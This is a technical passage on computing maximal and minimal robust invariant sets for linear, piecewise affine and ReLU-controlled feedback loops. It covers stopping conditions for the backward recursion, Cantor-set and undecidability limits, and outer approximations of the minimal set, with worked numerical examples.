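Benlaoukli, Olaru and Boucher proposed running both recursions for piecewise affine loops. They presented the proposal in *Computation and bounding of robust invariant sets for uncertain systems*, at the same 2008 congress where Raković and Fiacchini presented their method. The loops came from model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly optimises its commands over a short future horizon. For a linear plant with linear constraints, the resulting controller is a piecewise affine function of the state, as a ReLU network is.

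Their upper approximation starts from all regions of the controller and at each step removes the states that leave the current set. Their lower approximation starts from only the region that contains the origin, where the loop is linear. If the loop is also stable there, the ordinary recursion finds an initial invariant set in finitely many steps. They then repeatedly add the states from any region that enter the current set in one step.

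They measure the remaining uncertainty as the smallest distance ε by which one must enlarge the lower set to cover the upper one. Since the upper sets shrink and the lower sets grow, ε never increases. A user can run both recursions until ε is small enough and then keep the lower set, which is invariant. Their proof does not show that ε tends to zero. In the two-neuron loop with the seed [0.5, 1.5], the upper set is [−3, 3] at every step and the lower set never extends below 0.1, so ε stays above 3.1.

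Benlaoukli and colleagues treat a lower set that stops growing as the exact maximal set. Their loops have no additive disturbance, and their robust version instead lets the plant's matrices vary within known bounds. With additive disturbances, a lower set can stop growing before it reaches M. In the saturating example, the seed [−0.2, 0.2] stops growing immediately, although M is nine times as wide. For a loop x+ = f(x) + w, only agreement between the upper and lower sets proves that a growing run has found M.

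## When the backward recursion stops after finitely many steps

The backward recursion never stops in the saturating example, but in other loops it reaches the maximal RPI set M exactly after a few steps. It then returns M as a finite list of inequalities. When the recursion doesn't stop, it produces only outer approximations of M, none of which is RPI.

Wang and Axehill call M finitely determined if M = X_k for some finite k, and they call the smallest such k the determination index. If X is itself RPI, the index is 0.

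### Exit times

A state in X is unsafe if some disturbance sequence can eventually drive it out of X, and its exit time is the first step at which this can happen. The iterate X_k contains every state in X except those with an exit time of at most k. So M = X_k exactly when no exit time exceeds k, and the determination index is the longest exit time. If exit times have no upper bound, the recursion never stops.

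In the saturating example, the outcome depends on how large X is. Let X = [−r, r] and leave everything else unchanged:

| r | M | Determination index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | empty | 5 |
| 1.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | 0 |
| 1.8 | [−1.8, 1.8] | 0 |
| 1.81 | [−1.8, 1.8] | none |
| 3 | [−1.8, 1.8] | none |

For r = 1.5, the worst-case next state from the right end of X is 1.5 · 1.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.35, so X is RPI and the recursion stops at once. For r = 0.19, the constant disturbance w = 0.1 takes the state from 0 through 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875 to about 0.194, so it leaves X at step 5. From every other state in X, some disturbance sequence drives the state out of X in at most five steps.

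When r is above 1.8, the recursion never stops, because states just above 1.8 can take arbitrarily many steps to leave X. Under w = 0.1, such a state's excess over 1.8 grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. With X = [−3, 3], for example, a state one millionth above 1.8 cannot leave before step 35.

### The theorem for linear loops

In 1991, Gilbert and Tan showed that the recursion stops for a linear loop without disturbances if the loop is asymptotically stable, the whole state can be determined from the constrained outputs over time, and the constraint set is bounded with the origin in its interior. Kolmanovsky and Gilbert added bounded disturbances in 1998. Pluymers, Rossiter and colleagues, in *The Efficient Computation of Polyhedral Invariant Sets for Linear Systems*, extended Gilbert and Tan's set to loops whose matrix is uncertain. Wang and Axehill's 2026 theorem allows both disturbances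 and an uncertain matrix, and gives an explicit limit on the number of steps.

For a single matrix C, the loop is x+ = Cx + w, and the theorem has three premises:

- Deviations decay exponentially. There are constants c ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that the norm of Cᵏ is at most cρᵏ for every k.
- X contains a nonempty closed RPI set S with a margin ε > 0, so every point within distance ε of S lies in X.
- Some iterate X_j is bounded. Let β be the largest distance from a point of X_j to S.

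Then M = X_{q−1} for every whole number q ≥ j + 1 with

cρ^q β ≤ ε.

If the matrix can change from step to step, the first premise must hold for every product of k admissible matrices.

The proof compares two trajectories under the same disturbances. One starts at any x₀ in X_j and the other at s₀, the point of S nearest to x₀. The disturbances cancel in the difference between the trajectories, which after q steps is C^q(x₀ − s₀). Its norm is at most cρ^q β, and therefore at most ε. The second trajectory is still in S because S is RPI. The first is within ε of the second, so it lies in X.

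Every trajectory from X_j therefore satisfies the constraint at time q, which in the notation of the incremental recursion means X_j ⊆ Y_q. Since q − 1 ≥ j and the iterates shrink, X_{q−1} ⊆ X_j ⊆ Y_q. This inclusion satisfies the incremental stopping test at step q − 1, so X_{q−1} = M.

Solving the inequality for q gives

q ≥ ln(cβ/ε) / ln(1/ρ),

rounded up, and at least j + 1. Here is a case small enough to check by hand:

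x+ = −0.5x + w, |w| ≤ 0.1, X = [−1, 3].

The interval S = [−0.2, 0.2] is RPI, because its next states have magnitude at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Its left end is 0.8 from the boundary of X, so ε = 0.8. X is already bounded, so j = 0. The point of X furthest from S is 3, at distance 2.8, so β = 2.8. With c = 1 and ρ = 0.5, ρ^q β is 1.4 for q = 1 and 0.7 for q = 2, which is less than ε. So q = 2 is enough, and M = X_1.

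The recursion confirms this. States above 1.8 can fall below −1 in one step, so X_1 = [−1, 1.8]. The next states from X_1 lie between −1 and 0.6, so X_1 is RPI. The bound is exact here, but it depends on the choice of S. With S = [−0.5, 0.5], the margin is 0.5 and β is 2.5, so q = 3 and the bound guarantees only that M = X_2.

S can be any RPI set with a margin, so it need not be the smallest one. Wang and Axehill suggest using an ellipsoid L, centred at the origin, that every admissible matrix maps into λL for some λ < 1. If W fits inside νL, the scaled ellipsoid ν/(1−λ) · L is RPI. Measuring distances with the norm whose unit ball is L also gives c = 1 and ρ = λ.

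The bound grows slowly with the size of X but quickly as the decay weakens. If β is ten times ε and c = 1, then q is 4 for ρ = 0.5, 22 for ρ = 0.9 and 230 for ρ = 0.99. Halving the margin adds one step at ρ = 0.5 and about 69 at ρ = 0.99.

The same trend appears in computed examples. Wang and Axehill took a two-state loop with an uncertain matrix and multiplied the matrices by 0.80, 0.88, 0.94, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.01. They tuned these factors so that the determination index ran from 1 to 6. For another two-state loop, whose matrix could be any average of four given matrices, the recursion stopped at step 5. M then had 24 faces and covered about 81% of X.

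### Bounds known in advance

Kolmanovsky and Gilbert's method adds constraints until they become redundant. As Nguyen, Olaru and Stoican, in *On Maximal Robustly Positively Invariant Sets*, point out, the user does not know beforehand how many steps this takes, and the number can be very large. They look for an s such that every trajectory from X is back in X at time s, whatever it did in between:

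CˢX + (W + CW + … + Cˢ⁻¹W) ⊆ X.

This is the condition X ⊆ Y_s, so it implies M = X_{s−1}.

Another test requires less computation. Let F be the minimal RPI set, and let Z = X ⊖ F, the set of shifts that keep F inside X. The test is whether CˢZ ⊆ Z. The smallest s that passes is 19 for a two-state loop that rotates the state and scales it by 0.9 at each step, and 7 for a four-state loop.

The derivation shows that the condition on X implies the cheaper test. The converse is false, so the test gives a lower limit on s but does not prove that the recursion has finished. Suppose C rotates the plane by 45 degrees and divides lengths by √2, X is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and each component of the disturbance is at most 0.1 in magnitude. F extends 0.4 in each coordinate direction, so Z is the square with both coordinates between −0.6 and 0.6. C maps the corners of Z to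 midpoints of its sides, so the test passes at s = 1. If passing were sufficient, M would equal X. But C maps the corner (1, 1) of X to (0, 1), and a disturbance can raise the second coordinate to 1.1, which is outside X. A program that uses the cheaper test must still run the ordinary stopping test at the end.

### What happens without a margin or a bounded iterate

Exponential decay alone does not make the recursion stop, even for a linear loop without disturbances. Let the first coordinate halve at every step and let the second shrink to a quarter:

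x₁+ = 0.5x₁, x₂+ = 0.25x₂.

Let X be the part of the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] where x₂ ≤ x₁. The origin is an invariant point, but it lies on the boundary of X, so its margin is zero. At time k, the constraint x₂ ≤ x₁ becomes x₂ ≤ 2ᵏx₁ in terms of the initial state. If x₁ is negative, the inequality eventually fails, but it takes longer the closer x₁ is to zero. From (−0.001, −1), the state leaves X at step 10. M is the part of X with x₁ ≥ 0, and no iterate of the backward recursion equals it.

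This example also limits the lemma on finite determination in Schaich and Cannon's *Robust positively invariant sets for state dependent and scaled disturbances*. The paper considers linear loops in which the disturbance set may depend on the state, as it does when w stands for a linearisation error. The lemma requires a stable loop and constraints that bound the state over time, but it has no margin condition. The two-coordinate loop meets these requirements with W = {0}, yet its recursion never stops. The lemma's proof uses a ball inside X whose preimages grow until they cover any bounded set, which works only if the ball is centred at the origin and the accumulated disturbances leave room for it.

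In experiments, the recursion stopped for loops with a proper margin. For a steel ball held up by an electromagnet, it needed three iterations when the error bound depended on the state. It needed seven in a second computation for the ball, which used fixed error bounds and adjustable limits on the disturbances and the current.

The requirement that some iterate be bounded is easy to meet, because X is usually a box. It can also hold when X is unbounded. For example, if X limits only a cart's position, a cart moving too fast soon leaves the allowed range, so a later iterate also limits the speed.

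If every iterate is unbounded, the recursion may never stop, even with a good margin. In the same two-coordinate loop, if X is the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the origin now has a margin of about 0.7. For each k ≥ 1, the state (2ᵏ⁺¹, 1 − 4ᵏ) first leaves X at step k, so exit times again have no upper limit.

### Contracting neural loops

For a linear loop, the proof uses the matrix only to show that two trajectories under the same disturbances approach each other. A neural loop can have this property too. Suppose the closed-loop map is a contraction on X, so that for some ρ < 1 and all x and y in X,

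‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖.

Let S be a closed RPI set inside X with margin ε, and let X be bounded, with β the largest distance from a point of X to S. Choose q ≥ 1 with ρ^q β ≤ ε. Take any x₀ in X_{q−1}, start a second trajectory at the nearest point of S, and apply the same disturbances to both. The first trajectory stays in X up to time q − 1 by the definition of X_{q−1}, and the second stays in S because S is RPI. The contraction inequality therefore holds at each of the q steps, so the trajectories are at most ρ^q β apart at time q. The first is then within ε of S and so lies in X. Every point of X_{q−1} therefore satisfies the constraint at step q, which gives X_q = X_{q−1} and M = X_{q−1}.

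The map only has to be a contraction on X, however the network behaves outside it, because the states in X_{q−1} cannot leave X before time q.

For a continuous ReLU loop and a convex X, the matrices of the affine pieces are enough to check the premise. Let C_i = A + BK_i be the matrix on region i. The straight segment from y to x crosses finitely many regions. Adding up the changes of f along it gives

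f(x) − f(y) = C̄(x − y),

where C̄ is a weighted average of the C_i, and each weight is the fraction of the segment that lies in region i. If every C_i has norm at most ρ, so does every average, and f is a contraction. A jump in f would add a term that does not shrink with the distance between x and y, so the argument needs continuity.

Replacing −0.5x with 0.25 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x) gives a simple ReLU version of the hand-worked loop. The slope is −0.25 for negative x and −0.5 for positive x, so ρ is still 0.5. The interval [−0.2, 0.2] is still RPI with the same ε and β, and the bound again gives M = X_1 = [−1, 1.8].

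The averages also link ReLU loops to Wang and Axehill's theorem, which covers matrices that vary from step to step. If every product of k such averages has norm at most cρᵏ, the theorem's step bound applies unchanged. This condition is weaker than one-step contraction because c may exceed 1.

The joint spectral radius of the matrices C_i, which is the fastest growth per step over all orders of the matrices, must be below 1. Stability of each C_i on its own is not enough. For example, suppose one matrix maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and another maps it to (0, 2x₁). Applying either one twice gives zero, but alternating them doubles the state at every step. If the joint spectral radius is below 1, then all products of some finite length have norm below 1, so checking longer and longer products will eventually confirm it.

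*Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems* (Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers, 2017) analyses linear loops in which a graph restricts which matrix can follow which. In one example, each step multiplies the state by −2 or by 0.25, but −2 never occurs twice in a row, so the state shrinks over time. The paper also gives upper bounds on the number of iterations for such systems. In a ReLU loop, the current state determines which matrix applies, which also restricts the order. However, a restriction on single trajectories does not automatically apply to the difference between two trajectories, because C̄ can include regions that neither one visits.

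Contraction is a severe requirement for an unstable plant. Where the command is saturated at its limit, the network's output is constant, so K_i = 0 and C_i = A. Since the plant is unstable, A has norm above 1 in every induced norm. The loop therefore cannot be a contraction on any X that contains an open subset of the saturated region.

The recursion can also stop without contraction. In the saturating example with X = [−1.5, 1.5], the slope is 1.5 near both ends of X, yet the recursion stops at once.

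### Why stability near the origin is not enough

With X = [−3, 3], the saturating example meets every premise of the linear theorem except decay. X is bounded, and the slope near the origin is 0.5. The accumulated disturbances fill the interval [−0.2, 0.2], which is an RPI set with a margin of 2.8, and β is also 2.8.

Using this local slope in the bound gives a wrong answer. With c = 1, ρ = 0.5 and β = ε, the inequality holds for q = 1, which would mean M = X_0 = [−3, 3], but from x = 3 the state leaves X in one step. The slope is 0.5 only between −1 and 1. Beyond this range, the distance between two trajectories on the same side grows by a factor of 1.5 in each step.

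More generally, if f is continuous, X is closed and bounded, and M is nonempty and does not touch the boundary of X, then the recursion cannot stop after finitely many steps, so M is not finitely determined.

To see this, let δ > 0 be the distance from M to the outside of X, and fix any number of steps k. Start one trajectory in M and another near it, and apply the same disturbances to both. Since f is continuous, the second trajectory stays less than δ from the first for k steps if it starts close enough, and the same starting distance works for all of M because X is closed and bounded. The first trajectory never leaves M, so the second stays in X for k steps and its starting state belongs to X_k. Every iterate therefore contains a thin layer of states around M, so none equals M.

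In the saturating example, M ends at ±1.8 and X at ±3, so the recursion never stops. The same happens in any continuous loop where X is large enough that limited actuator strength, rather than the edge of X, determines how far the safe states extend. A smaller X can make the recursion stop, but it may also exclude safe states. For example, X = [−1.5, 1.5] gives an exact answer at step 0 but excludes the safe states between 1.5 and 1.8 on each side.

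M can be simple even when the recursion never stops. Here M is an interval whose half-width solves a simple equation. A program that only applies the recursion will not find this half-width, but it can check in one step that the interval is invariant.

### One neuron and a Cantor set

A single neuron can make M so complicated that no finite list of polytopes describes it. Let the plant be x+ = 3x + u, let the network compute u = −6 ReLU(x − 0.5), and let X = [0, 1], without disturbances. The closed loop is

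x+ = 3x − 6 ReLU(x − 0.5).

For x ≤ 0.5 the next state is 3x, and for x ≥ 0.5 it is 3 − 3x. The graph is a tent with its peak of 1.5 at x = 0.5. States strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 go above 1 and leave X, so the first iterate is

X_1 = [0, 1/3] ∪ [2/3, 1].

The loop stretches each of these two intervals to cover [0, 1]. The next step therefore removes the open middle third of each, which leaves four intervals of length 1/9. In general, X_k consists of 2ᵏ intervals of length 3⁻ᵏ. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 intervals with a total length of about 0.0003.

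The intersection M of all iterates is the Cantor set. It contains no interval, because the interval lengths 3⁻ᵏ tend to zero. It contains infinitely many points, because the endpoints of every interval in every iterate reach 0 after finitely many steps and stay there. A polytope on the line is an interval or a single point, so M is not a finite union of polytopes, and the recursion cannot stop.

The Cantor set contains 0 and 1, so M touches the boundary of X in this example. Touching the boundary is necessary for finite determination when the loop is continuous, M is nonempty, and X is closed and bounded, but it is not sufficient. The example satisfies the margin premise, since the fixed point 0.75 lies 0.25 from the boundary of X, but it fails the decay premise because the slope has magnitude 3 everywhere.

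Even so, we can determine whether a rational state belongs to M by following its trajectory for finitely many steps. If x is a fraction with denominator d, so are 3x and 3 − 3x. Only d + 1 such fractions lie in [0, 1], so the trajectory either leaves X or repeats a state within d + 1 steps. For example, the trajectory from 0.1 goes to 0.3, then 0.9, then back to 0.3, so it never leaves X and 0.1 belongs to M.

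With disturbances |w| ≤ 0.05, the next state is certain to stay in an interval of length ℓ only if the undisturbed next state is at least 0.05 from both ends, which leaves a length of ℓ − 0.1. The preimage under a slope of magnitude 3 is a third as long, so the new length is (ℓ − 0.1)/3. Starting from 1, the lengths are 0.3 and then about 0.067, after which the formula gives a negative value. The possible next states from any point form an interval, which must fit inside a single piece because gaps separate the pieces. The third iterate is therefore empty, and the recursion stops with M = ∅.

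The same happens for any disturbance bound δ > 0, because the length after k steps, (1 + δ)3⁻ᵏ − δ, eventually becomes negative. Even with δ = 0.000001, the thirteenth iterate is empty. The safe states of the undisturbed loop were safe only with perfect accuracy, so no real machine could use them.

Disturbances do not have this effect in every loop. In the saturating example, they move the ends of M from ±2 to ±1.8, but the recursion never stops, with or without them.

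### Convergence from the whole constraint set

Without disturbances, a weaker condition than contraction is enough for finite determination. Raković and Villanueva prove this for polynomial loops if X is a closed, bounded set described by polynomial inequalities, its interior contains an asymptotically stable equilibrium, and every trajectory that starts in X converges to this equilibrium. They tested the recursion on a polynomial loop with two states, using a diamond, a disc and a square as constraint sets, and found M = X_2 in all three cases.

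The recursion's finite stopping follows from continuity alone, so it also holds for ReLU loops. The polynomials give M a convenient description. Around the equilibrium there is an open set U of states whose trajectories stay in X forever. Every state in X reaches U after some number of steps, and by continuity the states near it reach U at the same step. Since X is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. Let T ≥ 1 be at least as large as each of their arrival times. From time T on, all trajectories that started in X are in X, including those that left it temporarily. So X ⊆ Y_T, and M = X_{T−1}.

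A similar argument works with disturbances if W is closed as well as bounded. Suppose X contains an RPI set N, and every disturbance sequence takes every state of X into the interior of N at some time. If we cover all pairs of a starting state and a disturbance sequence, instead of the starting states alone, we again get a common time T, and the recursion stops by step T − 1. Unlike the contraction argument, this one gives no formula for T.

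The condition must hold on all of X. In the undisturbed saturating example, the states strictly between −2 and 2 converge to zero. The condition holds for X = [−1.9, 1.9], and the recursion stops immediately. It fails for X = [−3, 3], where the half-widths 2 + (2/3)ᵏ shrink toward 2 but never reach it, so the recursion never stops.

### Limits on any algorithm

A better algorithm could still find M where the recursion runs for ever, as solving one equation does in the saturating example. No algorithm can do this for ReLU loops in general, as the two-counter construction by Schilling and Zimmermann proves for loops with three states and no disturbances. One state stores the current program line. If the halting line has the highest number, n, and X is the half-space in which the line number is at most n − 0.5, then the starting state belongs to M exactly when the program never halts.

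Every iterate is a finite union of polyhedra, so when the weights are integers, a computer can carry out each recursion step and stopping test exactly. If the recursion stopped for every such loop, a program could compute M, check whether the starting state belongs to it, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The recursion therefore runs forever for some of these loops, and no other method can decide for every such loop whether a given state belongs to M.

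The counters can grow without limit, so X is unbounded in this construction. The difficulty remains when X is bounded. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed in *Computability with Low-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (1994) that piecewise affine maps in two dimensions can simulate any Turing machine. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can store the tape, with the digits of each number encoding the symbols on one side of the reading head. So no algorithm can decide, for all such maps, whether a given starting point ever reaches a given region. In one dimension, they needed maps more complicated than piecewise affine ones with finitely many pieces.

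The convergence condition of the previous section is also undecidable in general. *Deciding Stability and Mortality of Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems* (Blondel, Bournez, Koiran, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 2001) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every piecewise affine map in two or more dimensions, whether all trajectories converge to zero. This result allows maps with jumps. *The Stability of Saturated Linear Dynamical Systems Is Undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis, 2001) proves that the question is also undecidable for continuous piecewise affine maps in three dimensions, which include ReLU loops. An algorithm does exist for continuous maps in one dimension.

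A related limit applies to loops that switch freely between several matrices. Athanasopoulos and colleagues, citing a 2000 result by Blondel and Tsitsiklis, note that the existence of an invariant set is undecidable when the joint spectral radius is exactly 1. When the radius is below 1, the search through products described above does end.

An engineer can still check a particular network for contraction by computing a norm for each of finitely many matrices. The constructions behind these theorems also include no disturbances. The planar simulation stores distant tape symbols as digits far to the right of the decimal point, and a disturbance of any fixed size overwrites them, just as it emptied the Cantor set. The proof for bounded planar maps therefore does not extend to loops in which a disturbance of fixed size acts on every state.

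## The smallest invariant set and the accumulation of disturbances

Persistent disturbances keep the state of even a stable loop moving within some region, and the minimal RPI set is the smallest such region. Tube-based robust model predictive controllers tighten their constraints by the size of an RPI set, as Trodden notes, so a smaller set leaves more of the safe region usable.

### Adding up disturbances in a linear loop

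Take a stable linear loop x+ = Cx + w, with W closed, and start it at the origin. One step leads to w₀, two steps to Cw₀ + w₁, and k steps to

x_k = w_{k−1} + Cw_{k−2} + … + Cᵏ⁻¹w₀.

Each disturbance can be any point of W, whatever the others are. The states that the loop can reach at step k therefore form the set

R_k = W + CW + … + Cᵏ⁻¹W.

Older disturbances count for less, because every step multiplies them by C once more. If the norm of Cᵏ is at most cρᵏ with ρ < 1, and no disturbance is longer than ω, then every point of R_k lies within cω/(1 − ρ) of the origin. The infinite sum

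F = W + CW + C²W + …

is therefore bounded. For x+ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, it is an interval of half-width 0.1(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2.

Multiplying F by C turns each term into the next, and adding W restores the first term. So CF + W = F, and F is RPI.

F also lies inside every other nonempty closed RPI set S. Let r = v₀ + Cv₁ + C²v₂ + … be any point of F, and let s be any state in S. Apply the disturbances v_{k−1}, …, v₁, v₀ in that order, starting from s. After k steps the state is

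Cᵏs + v₀ + Cv₁ + … + Cᵏ⁻¹v_{k−1},

and it lies in S because S is RPI. As k grows, Cᵏs vanishes and the rest tends to r. Since S is closed, it contains r. F is therefore the minimal RPI set, and a stable linear loop has only one. Wang and Axehill prove the same for loops whose matrix can vary from step to step, provided that all products of the matrices decay exponentially.

If W contains the origin, the sets R_k grow towards F from inside. Otherwise they may move as well as grow. For example, with disturbances between 0.1 and 0.2, the loop x+ = 0.5x + w gives R_1 = [0.1, 0.2] and R_2 = [0.15, 0.3], and the limit is F = [0.2, 0.4]. Starting from the origin, the state can equal 0.1 only at the first step. Wang and Axehill therefore define the limit as the set of points to which the sets R_k keep coming arbitrarily close, however large k becomes.

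The incremental form of the backward recursion already used these sums, since it tightens a constraint p·x ≤ q at time k by h(R_k, p).

### Why the sum rarely ends

Each step adds one term, R_{k+1} = R_k + CᵏW, which moves the edge of the set outwards by h(CᵏW, y) in direction y. If W has the origin in its interior, this distance is zero in every direction only when Cᵏ = 0, so the sum ends only if some power of C is zero. Nguyen and colleagues say the set can be computed exactly only under this restrictive assumption.

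An example from Kouramas, Raković and colleagues, in *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, shows both cases. Their controlled plant has an uncertain entry λ between 0 and 0.4, and one step takes

(x₁, x₂) to (−λx₁, −1.2x₁) + w,

where each component of w is at most 0.1 in magnitude. If λ stays at 0, applying the matrix twice gives zero, so F = W + CW and two steps reach it. If λ stays at 0.4, a disturbance in x₁ never dies out completely. The second coordinate of R_k then extends to 0.1, 0.22, 0.268, 0.2872 and so on, and approaches 0.3 without reaching it.

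An infinite sum can still have a simple value. With λ = 0.4, F is a hexagon, because C flattens every set onto one line and F is therefore W plus a single line segment. Another easy case arises when C^sW is an exact copy of W scaled by some α < 1. The terms then repeat in blocks of s, each block α times the size of the one before. If W is convex, the blocks add up to

F = R_s + αR_s + α²R_s + … = R_s/(1 − α).

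The earlier loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and divides lengths by √2 is such a case. Two steps map its square W to a square with sides half as long, so s = 2, α = 0.5 and F = 2(W + CW), which is an octagon.

### An outer approximation that is itself invariant

For a general matrix, C^sW is not a scaled copy of W, but it fits inside one if s is large enough. Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, built on this their method for a convex, closed and bounded W with the origin in its interior. Find a number of steps s and a factor α < 1 with

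C^sW ⊆ αW,

and take the set

S = R_s/(1 − α).

S is RPI. To see why, multiply the next-state set CS + W by 1 − α, which gives

CW + C²W + … + C^sW + (1 − α)W.

The term C^sW lies inside αW, and αW + (1 − α)W = W because W is convex. The whole sum therefore lies inside W + CW + … + C^{s−1}W = R_s. Dividing by 1 − α again gives CS + W ⊆ S. Since F lies in every nonempty closed RPI set, S contains F.

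The error bound uses the fact that R_s lies inside F. Because R_s is convex, S equals R_s plus a copy of R_s scaled by α/(1 − α). So S extends beyond F by at most αM(s)/(1 − α), where M(s) is the largest norm of any point in R_s. This is no more than a chosen tolerance ε when

α ≤ ε/(ε + M(s)).

The search for s always ends, because α can tend to zero as s grows while M(s) stays bounded.

Kouramas and colleagues turn the test into an algorithm that builds and scales the Minkowski sum only after the test passes. If f_j·w ≤ g_j are the inequalities of W, the smallest α for a given s is the largest of the ratios h(W, (C^s)ᵀf_j)/g_j. In the maximum norm, M(s) is the largest of several sums of support functions along the coordinate axes, and increasing s by one adds one term to each sum. Computing α and M(s) takes only small linear programs, or a direct formula if W is a box.

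In their example with λ fixed at 0.4, the numbers for ε = 0.01 are:

| s | Smallest α | M(s) | Largest α allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.268 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 0.287 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.0307 | 0.2949 | 0.0328 |

The method cannot start at s = 1 because a disturbance in x₁ reappears in x₂ at 1.2 times its size. Five steps are enough for the required accuracy. The resulting set extends to about 0.304 in x₂, compared with 0.3 for F.

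When the matrix is uncertain, Kouramas and colleagues replace each term CᵏW by the convex hull of the images of W under all products of k matrices. The scaled sum is still RPI, but ε measures its distance from the sum's limit, which can be larger than the minimal RPI set. This is because the sum lets each disturbance have its own sequence of matrices, while in the real loop all disturbances pass through one common sequence.

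Other methods sacrifice accuracy or invariance to reduce computation. For example, any set that contains F and lies in X is enough to confirm that F fits inside X, whether or not that set is RPI. Ong and Gilbert, in *Outer Approximations of The Minimal Disturbance Invariant Set*, study two families of outer approximations. The first enlarges each R_k by the smallest possible factor, and the resulting sets are not invariant. The second uses the enlarged sum as a constraint set and takes the maximal RPI set within it.

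Trodden fixes the directions of the faces in advance, leaving only their distances from the origin unknown. An earlier method starts with all distances at zero and repeatedly raises each one to match how far the next-state set extends in its direction. The limit is the smallest RPI set with those face directions. Trodden proves that this update leaves only one choice of distances unchanged, and therefore finds it by solving a single linear program. If no RPI set has the chosen directions, the program has no finite optimum.

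With horizontal and vertical faces, the example with λ = 0.4 gives two equations, q₁ = 0.4q₁ + 0.1 and q₂ = 1.2q₁ + 0.1. The smallest RPI box is therefore [−1/6, 1/6] × [−0.3, 0.3]. All four sides of the box touch the hexagon F, but the box has about 36% more area. Further iterations do not reduce this difference, but adding face directions would.

### When disturbances no longer add up

In a loop with a ReLU controller, the later effect of a disturbance depends on where the state is. In the saturating example, a disturbance of 0.1 has an effect of 0.05 one step later if it acts at x = 0.5, but 0.15 if it acts at x = 1.5. The set of reachable states is therefore no longer a sum of separate contributions from each disturbance.

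The forward recursion keeps the exact reachable set without splitting it up:

R_0 = {0}, R_{k+1} = f(R_k) + W.

R_k is still exactly the set of states the loop can reach from the origin at step k. The recursion gives the partial sums above for a linear loop, but for a ReLU loop, f has to act on all of R_k, one affine piece at a time.

If the origin belongs to R_1, as it does when f(0) = 0 and W contains zero, then R_0 ⊆ R_1. Applying the recursion to both sides gives R_k ⊆ R_{k+1} for all k. Let R_∞ be the closure of the union of these sets. If f is continuous, R_∞ is RPI, and every closed RPI set that contains the origin contains R_∞. This is weaker than the linear result, where every nonempty closed RPI set contains F, even if it excludes the origin.

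A network with constant terms may have f(0) ≠ 0, and the reachable sets then need not be nested. In the earlier loop x+ = 3.9 − 2 min(|x|, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the recursion gives R_1 = [3.8, 4] and then [1.8, 2] at every later step, which is the minimal RPI set. A program that kept the union of all the reachable sets would also include the origin and [3.8, 4], which the loop visits only once.

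The forward recursion can also reach the exact smallest invariant set in finitely many steps where a linear one would not. Consider the loop that doubles the state, clips the result to [−1, 1] and adds a disturbance of up to 0.1. Starting from the origin, the successive sets have half-widths 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.1. They stop growing because the clipped part of the map is flat. Whenever R_{k+1} ⊆ R_k, the set R_k is RPI and the program can stop.

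In the saturating example, the recursion never leaves the middle region, where f(x) = 0.5x. Each half-width is half the previous one plus 0.1, so

R_k = [−0.2(1 − 0.5ᵏ), 0.2(1 − 0.5ᵏ)],

and the limit is [−0.2, 0.2]. This interval lies inside every nonempty closed RPI subset of X. All such subsets lie in M = [−1.8, 1.8], and with no disturbance, every state in M converges to zero. From near zero, suitable disturbances then bring the state as close as desired to any point of [−0.2, 0.2].

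Without the restriction to X, [−0.2, 0.2] is no longer contained in every closed RPI set. The interval [2.2, ∞) is also RPI, because even the most favourable disturbance only takes x = 2.2 to 1.5 · 2.2 − 1 − 0.1 = 2.2. This interval is disjoint from [−0.2, 0.2]. It also contains no minimal RPI set, since [a, ∞) is RPI for every a ≥ 2.2 and one can always choose a larger a.

### Two minimal sets in one loop

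A bounded region can also contain more than one minimal RPI set. Consider

x+ = 0.5x + clip(x, −1, 1) + w, |w| ≤ 0.1,

where clip(x, −1, 1) limits x to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. The plant alone would halve the state at every step, but the network pushes the state away from zero. The slope of f is 1.5 between −1 and 1, and 0.5 outside.

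On the right, f(x) = 0.5x + 1. The smallest next state from 1.8 is 0.9 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.8, and the largest from 2.2 is 1.1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.2, so [1.8, 2.2] is RPI. It contains no smaller nonempty closed RPI set, because the disturbances accumulate around x = 2 as they do around zero in a linear loop with slope 0.5. By symmetry, [−2.2, −1.8] is also minimal, and the two sets are disjoint.

Every nonempty closed RPI set contains at least one of them. From any state x ≥ 0, the constant disturbance w = 0.1 drives the state to 2.2, and other disturbances can then bring it near any point of [1.8, 2.2]. From any negative state, the constant disturbance w = −0.1 drives the state to the set on the left.

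The forward recursion from the origin finds neither set. Its half-widths are

0.1, 0.25, 0.475, 0.8125, 1.319, 1.759, 1.980, 2.090, …

and they approach 2.2. Accumulation from the origin therefore fills [−2.2, 2.2], which contains both minimal sets and everything between them. Starting the recursion at x = 2 instead gives intervals around 2 with half-widths 0.2(1 − 0.5ᵏ), which tend to [1.8, 2.2]. The summation formula fails altogether here. If one applied f repeatedly to W and added up the results, as the linear formula does with C, each term would eventually be close to [−2, 2] and the sum would grow without limit.

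As the disturbance bound δ increases to 0.5, the minimal set on the right widens as [2 − 2δ, 2 + 2δ], and at δ = 0.5 the two minimal sets are [1, 3] and [−3, −1]. At δ = 0.51, disturbances can push the state from one side to the other and back, and the only minimal RPI set is [−3.02, 3.02]. This set has length 6.04, compared with 2 for each of the earlier sets, although δ rose by only 2%. In a stable linear loop, scaling W scales F by the same factor. An error in the assumed disturbance bound can therefore matter far more in a loop with a neural network controller.

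### Minimal, reachable and attracting sets

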